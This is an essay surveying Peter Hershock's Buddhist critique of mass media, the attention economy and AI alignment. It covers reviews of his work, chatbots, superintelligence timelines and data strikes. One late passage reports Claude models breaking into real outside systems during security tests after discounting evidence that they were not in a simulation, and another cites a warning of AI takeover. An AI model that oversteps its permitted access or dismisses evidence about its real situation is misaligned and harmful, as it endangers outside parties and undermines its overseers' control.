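Graham challenges the alternative most directly, though he agrees with many parts of the book. Hershock contrasts Western individualism with cultures that put relationships first and see communication as sharing a common perspective. Graham replies that in much of the world, such relationships are "the stuff of abuse", and that communication often consists of giving orders. He writes that he became capable of what Hershock calls "limitless appreciation" only on the day he left the small community where he had lived, with its drinking and its few dominant people. He suspects that many communities are like this and always have been.

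Graham objects to Hershock's choice to measure the harm of the media by the attention they take from families and neighbours. If those neighbours are violent, a teenager may be safer spending the evening watching television, and may learn from a programme that other people live differently.

Hershock appears never to have answered Graham directly. His 1999 article came out before the review, and one passage in it makes the difficulty worse. He writes that in a karmic world there are "no objective warrants for disengagement", which is poor advice for someone with a violent husband. The maxim about responding as needed is more helpful, since the situation may require her to leave. Hershock also makes clear in 2006 that he does not think interdependence is good in itself. He mentions that people often abuse the pets that depend on them, and he asks whether a relationship makes everyone in it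 more capable. By that test, Graham's community was a bad one. But Graham could act on this judgement because he was free to leave, and Hershock's critique of independence undervalues that kind of freedom.

Despite his doubts, Graham recommends the book to readers interested in the philosophy of mass media and praises its "engaging mixture of passion and intelligence". He considers the main argument familiar but finds Hershock's detailed analyses of modern life interesting. He has "no argument" with the advice to direct attention to appreciating circumstances instead of controlling them.

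Specialist journals also reviewed the book. In *Philosophy East and West*, Barnhart explains its argument about control sympathetically. Extending his comparison with a dictator, he adds that such power reduces both ruler and ruled to an infantile level. A. Charles Muller (2001), a scholar of East Asian Buddhism, wrote a four-page review in *Religious Studies Review*.

The publisher's endorsements are warmer, as is usual for endorsements. Roger Ames calls the book "timely and exciting". He taught philosophy at the University of Hawai'i, where Hershock earned his doctorate, and he also edited the journal that published Barnhart's review. David Hall, Ames's frequent co-author, writes that the book calls for practice as well as reflection, and that it gives "some suggestions" for taking back consciousness from the media. Shigenori Nagatomo goes furthest, presenting Zen meditation as a matter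 of "the health and sanity of humanity".

### Later use

Doran makes the most substantial later use of the 1999 book. His paper, written around 2018, takes up the economist Kate Raworth's proposal for an economy that meets everyone's basic needs without exceeding ecological limits. He argues that people will not accept such limits while advertisers and media companies shape what they attend to, and he uses Hershock to explain how a habit of control makes people dependent on them. He also criticises another economist, Tim Jackson, for understating how far the attention economy weakens resistance to consumerism. Hershock concentrates on practice and relationships, whereas Doran connects meditation to "commoning", an institution through which people can apply their retrained attention by jointly looking after a shared resource such as an urban garden.

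Thrasher and Mouradian wrote their paper for a computer science course at the University of California, Davis, in 2011, so the book was still reaching engineering students twelve years after publication. They read the book alongside McLuhan and the economist Richard Layard's lectures on happiness. They conclude that adopting Hershock's outlook "comes at no cost", which is more optimistic than his book warrants, because he asks people to give up habits that hold their lives together.

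More recent writers on technology and attention tend to cite Hershock's 2021 book on artificial intelligence instead of *Reinventing the Wheel*. Others have approached the subject through Buddhist sources. Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, draws on Theravāda and Mahāyāna texts to ask how the attention economy might violate people's rights, and argues that they have more than a right to direct their attention as they choose. The article appeared in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*, which had published Hershock's essay on activism in 1999. In that essay, Hershock criticised the language of rights, Fortney's starting point, for protecting individuals at the expense of the relationships between them.

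## What Hershock's later work on AI keeps and changes

Hershock had developed much of his argument about artificial intelligence before he wrote about the subject. In the media chapter of *Buddhism in the Public Sphere* (2006), he repeats his claim that mass media draw attention out of homes and neighbourhoods whatever the programme. By then he also had to account for blogs, websites and hundreds of cable channels. He observes that media companies served as many niche audiences as they could find, which was almost the opposite of the single American culture that critics in the 1970s and 1980s had feared. He already calls the result an "attention economy".

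The chapter also explains why the niches suit people who value control. Two people can take turns controlling a situation, but they cannot both control it at once unless they agree about everything. Media give each of them a separate space to control. A couple who disagree about what to watch can each have a television, so neither has to persuade the other. Online, people can join or leave a community with one click, without committing to anything.

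Hershock's figures are less reliable. He gives the average American 35 hours of television a week, 20 of radio and 15 on the web, and predicts that media will soon fill 66 per cent of waking life. But many people have the radio on while they drive or cook. He also writes that film and television rarely let attention rest for more than a second or two, but the film scholar David Bordwell put the average shot in Hollywood films around 2000 at three to six seconds.

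### China and the attention economy 2.0

Hershock turned to AI during a 2017–18 fellowship with the Berggruen Institute in China. He spent six months there, according to AI & Faith, and was alarmed by how quickly people took up smartphones and social media. As he had in Bali thirty years earlier, he generalized from a place where new media had arrived fast, concluding that the rest of the world was going the same way and needed to "put the brakes on".

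The project he began there became *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (Hershock, 2021), which draws on Confucian and Socratic philosophy as well as Buddhism, according to the publisher's description. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, who had published his own Buddhist study of AI ethics in 2020, wrote a fourteen-page review of the book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*, *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2022). Hershock, Hongladarom, Doran and Fortney later signed *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending*, a manifesto published by Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2026).

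*The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (Hershock 2020), an article published the year before the book, gives the clearest account of the economics behind it. The article starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so the more information there is, the harder the companies supplying it must compete for attention. Simon's point explains this competition, whereas the 1999 book treats attention mainly as something families and villages lose.

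Hershock divides the history of that competition in two. In the attention economy 1.0, newspapers and broadcasters gathered a large audience and sold advertisers access to it, and everyone saw the same advertisement. The internet and the smartphone brought version 2.0, in which companies target individuals and users do "double duty". They consume what the companies offer, and their behaviour supplies the data that trains the companies' systems to hold their attention longer. *Valuing Intelligence*, the handout for one of Hershock's lectures, gives the example of Netflix, whose recommendations earn about $1 billion a year by getting subscribers to pick a film within the 90 seconds or so before they would go elsewhere.

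Networks are also hard to leave. The value of belonging to a hierarchy depends on how near the top one is, so it falls for most people as the organisation grows, whereas a network becomes more valuable to each member as others join. Hershock can therefore explain the lack of "exit rights" better than he could for television. A family without a television in 1999 could still telephone its friends, but someone who leaves the app that all her friends use to make plans may stop hearing from them.

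In his later work, Hershock also identifies who gains from the colonization of consciousness, which his colonial comparison had left open. In 2006 he denied that any corporate or state conspiracy lay behind it. By 2020 he names Google and Facebook, which by his figures took 83 per cent of all new online advertising revenue, and adds that governments want the same data for surveillance. The comparison is more convincing with identifiable colonizers. Identifying them also makes the problem more ordinary, because competition and privacy law can regulate a company but not a society's values.

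### The karmic spiral

Hershock connects this economy to Buddhism through what he calls a karmic spiral, a more precise version of his 1999 point that satisfying wants creates more of them. To get better at getting what they want, people must get better at wanting. Wanting involves a continuing sense of lack, so in the end they cannot want what they get. He thinks control reinforces itself in the same way.

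Both spirals are already in the 2006 chapter. The step from getting what we want to wanting more is doubtful. A woman who buys a good pair of glasses has what she wanted, and may not think about glasses again for years. Hershock does exempt some desires. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, a lecture he gave at Harvard in February 2020, he mentions a teacher who wants her students to surpass her. To satisfy that desire, she has to become better at helping many kinds of student. The glasses are a plainer exception, because wanting them is ordinary and ends when she gets them.

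The spiral therefore requires a reason for wants to start again, and the attention economy provides one. An optician can make a living from satisfied customers, but a company that sells advertising alongside an endless stream of videos earns nothing more from a viewer who has seen enough. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Hershock (2025) writes that digital platforms reward "desire turnover". If so, the spiral describes certain businesses better than human wanting in general.

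### Television, the feed and the chatbot

Suppose a woman watches broadcast television from seven until ten. Hershock's 1999 argument applies to her whole evening. Her attention goes to the screen instead of to her husband, her neighbours or the broken gate. She gets a little worse at amusing herself and a little more likely to watch again tomorrow. The broadcaster sells her attention together with everyone else's. It learns about her only through ratings, which estimate how many people of her age and sex were watching, and it may use them to adjust next season's schedule.

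A week later she spends the same three hours scrolling through short videos on her phone. Everything in the 1999 argument still applies, and the gate is still broken. But the phone also records which videos she finishes, skips or replays. A program uses this record to predict what will hold her attention, and her response to each video helps train it to choose later ones. Her husband, sitting beside her, gets different videos. Hershock's case against television includes nothing like this, because a broadcast is the same for every viewer.

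In the old dispute about content, Hershock's critics could say that a broadcaster might put on better programmes. Adding better videos to a feed, however, will do little if the system still picks whichever ones keep people watching, so here the medium does help to determine the content. But Hershock accepts that engineers chose this rule and can choose another. He told his Harvard audience that designers could build systems to reward concentration, an allowance he had not made for television.

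During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users the posts in their feeds in chronological order instead of the order the algorithm preferred. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm does hold attention, but after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. This is a difficulty for Hershock's stronger claim that such systems remake people from the inside. His 2024 essay for Buddhistdoor Global, *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, compares them to electrodes in the brain that cause actions people believe they chose. Three months may be too short to see such a change, and there is more to a person than politics, but the experiment found no effect as strong as that comparison implies.

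By 2026 the woman might spend her evening talking to a chatbot. In *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, Hershock (2026) reports that about a third of young American adults turn to AI for help with their personal lives. One in four use chatbots as friends, and one in ten admit to having a chatbot girlfriend or boyfriend. He concludes that the attention economy is becoming an "attachment economy", a phrase the Center for Humane Technology had already used in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026).

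Hershock's 1999 distinction between wanting and desiring fits chatbots better than it fitted television. Unlike a talk show, a chatbot answers, remembers and is always available, so a person can have something like friendship at will. Hershock notes that heavier use is associated with loneliness, less contact with other people and emotional dependence. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a four-week trial with 981 people. However, the participants decided how long to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to spend longer.

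### The ethical singularity

In AI, "singularity" usually means the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and may begin to pursue their own aims. Hershock thinks humanity will reach an "ethical singularity" first. In the Harvard lecture he defines this as the point at which evaluating systems of values becomes infinitely important, drawing on the mathematical sense of a singularity as a point where a function becomes infinite. He also compares it to a black hole, in which people can no more change their karma than light can escape. The two descriptions do not quite match, since people inside the black hole could no longer evaluate anything. He probably means that the evaluation is so urgent because people are about to lose the ability to do it.

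They would lose it through comfort. Hershock, who had just turned 65, said that he would not want a machine feeding him back the values he held at sixteen. Most people outgrow such values because acting on them causes trouble, as when a friend takes offence or a job goes badly. A system that anticipates every wish removes both the trouble and the reason to change. Hershock calls this a "karmic cul-de-sac". In the AI & Faith interview he likens it to the god realm of Buddhist cosmology, where life is so long and pleasant that nobody has the struggles that lead to awakening.

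He therefore describes the aim of aligning AI with human values as "a really good response to the wrong concern". His example is climate change. Governments have known about the danger for fifty years, and he thinks they failed to deal with it because environmental, economic, political and cultural values conflict, not because they lacked the science or technology. An AI that faithfully served all those values would intensify the conflict and leave less time to settle it.

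In the 2025 essay, Hershock describes this as a contrast between the technical "alignment problem" and an "alignment predicament". People solve a problem by finding a means to an end they already have. They face a predicament when their ends conflict, and they can resolve it only by changing some of those ends.

Alignment researchers have long known that people's current values are a poor target. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". Hershock could reply that nobody can calculate this in advance, since people find better values by living with one another. That would be a serious disagreement about how to align AI, but it wouldn't show that alignment is the wrong concern, because even people who had resolved their predicament would still need machines that did what they asked.

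Hershock proposes an "ethical ecosystem", in which Buddhist, Confucian, Islamic, liberal, indigenous and other traditions make up for one another's blind spots. To show the danger of building any one era's morality into machines, he told AI & Faith that Buddhists, whose tradition he shares, historically treated women as subordinate to men. The ecological comparison is less sound. He said at Harvard that species do not compete with each other, but grey squirrels from North America have displaced red squirrels across most of England. Moral traditions can displace one another too, and Hershock does not explain who would protect the weaker ones.

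### How far off is superintelligence?

Hershock also put superintelligence second because he thought it was remote. In the lecture he said the best estimates were perhaps 50, 200 or 1,000 years, but admitted that nobody knew. In the 2020 article he called it "a long distant worry". He expected the transformation that concerned him to take ten or twenty years.

That ranking is harder to defend now. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). Christiano may be wrong about the date, but it is no longer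 safe to plan on having fifty years.

Hershock seems to have changed his view as well. American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*, an undated notice of a later talk, describes the existential risks of superintelligence as "undeniable". Yet his 2025 essay gives one or two decades for the danger he has in mind, the same interval he gave five years earlier, and applies the phrase "existential risk" to the attention economy.

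Much of Hershock's case does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, since feeds already hold attention and learn from their users. *Why Buddhism and AI?*, from a Buddhist newsletter on the subject, likewise argues that AI's effects on society will be massive whether or not human-level AI is near. But his order of priorities does depend on the timing. He calls alignment the wrong concern on the assumption that people will face the ethical singularity long before superintelligence. If both may arrive within a decade, people need to work on both. A short timetable also makes his remedies less workable, because moral traditions need more than three years to learn to correct one another.

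Hershock also made an assumption about what AI systems are like. At Harvard, he described humans as generating intentions and machines as carrying them out. He gave the example of Viv, an assistant that could order roses for a user's mother, book her favourite restaurant and send a car for her. He feared that such systems would serve human intentions too well. This kind of help is also missing from the 1999 argument, because television never did anything on a viewer's behalf.

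They can also serve them badly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not. Nobody wanted the break-ins, which could happen without any conflict between the values of the people involved. Hershock's language has shifted a little in this direction. In January 2025 he called AI a "wish-fulfilling mirror", but in April 2026 he wrote that it is "not merely a mirror", because it emulates human conduct.

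### Fasting, strikes and redesign

Attention training remains central to Hershock's recommendations, and in the 2020 article he presents Buddhist practice as an "attention vaccine". He distinguishes between attention drawn by something external, as when a phone buzzes and its owner looks, and attention that a person directs and sustains.

Hershock is now more explicit that practice is not enough. He told the Harvard audience that people also need to change the technology. In the 2025 essay, he says designers should support skilled human practices instead of replacing them, foster concentration, promote freedom of attention and intention, and create settings in which people try to get better at responding to one another. A navigation app designed this way might teach a driver the route across town, and after a month she would no longer need it. Its maker would then lose a user, so companies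 are unlikely to adopt these aims without outside pressure.

In the AI & Faith interview, Hershock suggests two forms of pressure. Individuals can practise "digital fasting" by going without digital media for a time, and groups of users can hold "data strikes" by withholding their data together.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues came close to testing the fast in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The participants spent more time with family and friends, felt slightly better and used Facebook less after the experiment. This supports Hershock's view that screens draw some attention away from people nearby. But they also spent more time watching television alone.

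The case for data strikes rests on the premise that AI systems cannot improve without users' data. Hershock's handout contains a counterexample. AlphaGo, a program that had studied human games of Go, beat a human master. It then lost 100 games to none against AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules and played against itself. Go is a special case because its rules settle who has won, but a computer can also check many answers in mathematics and programming, and developers now train models on such problems. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, without giving it worked solutions to copy. That model had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but its developers already had the writing, and a strike cannot take back what people have published.

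A feed is more vulnerable to a data strike, because its users' tastes change and it has to learn who will like each new video. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against recommendation systems and concluded that such strikes could work, although organisers would face difficult trade-offs. A strike could therefore hurt the companies that hold the attention of the woman on her sofa, but it would do much less to slow the development of the models that worry Christiano.
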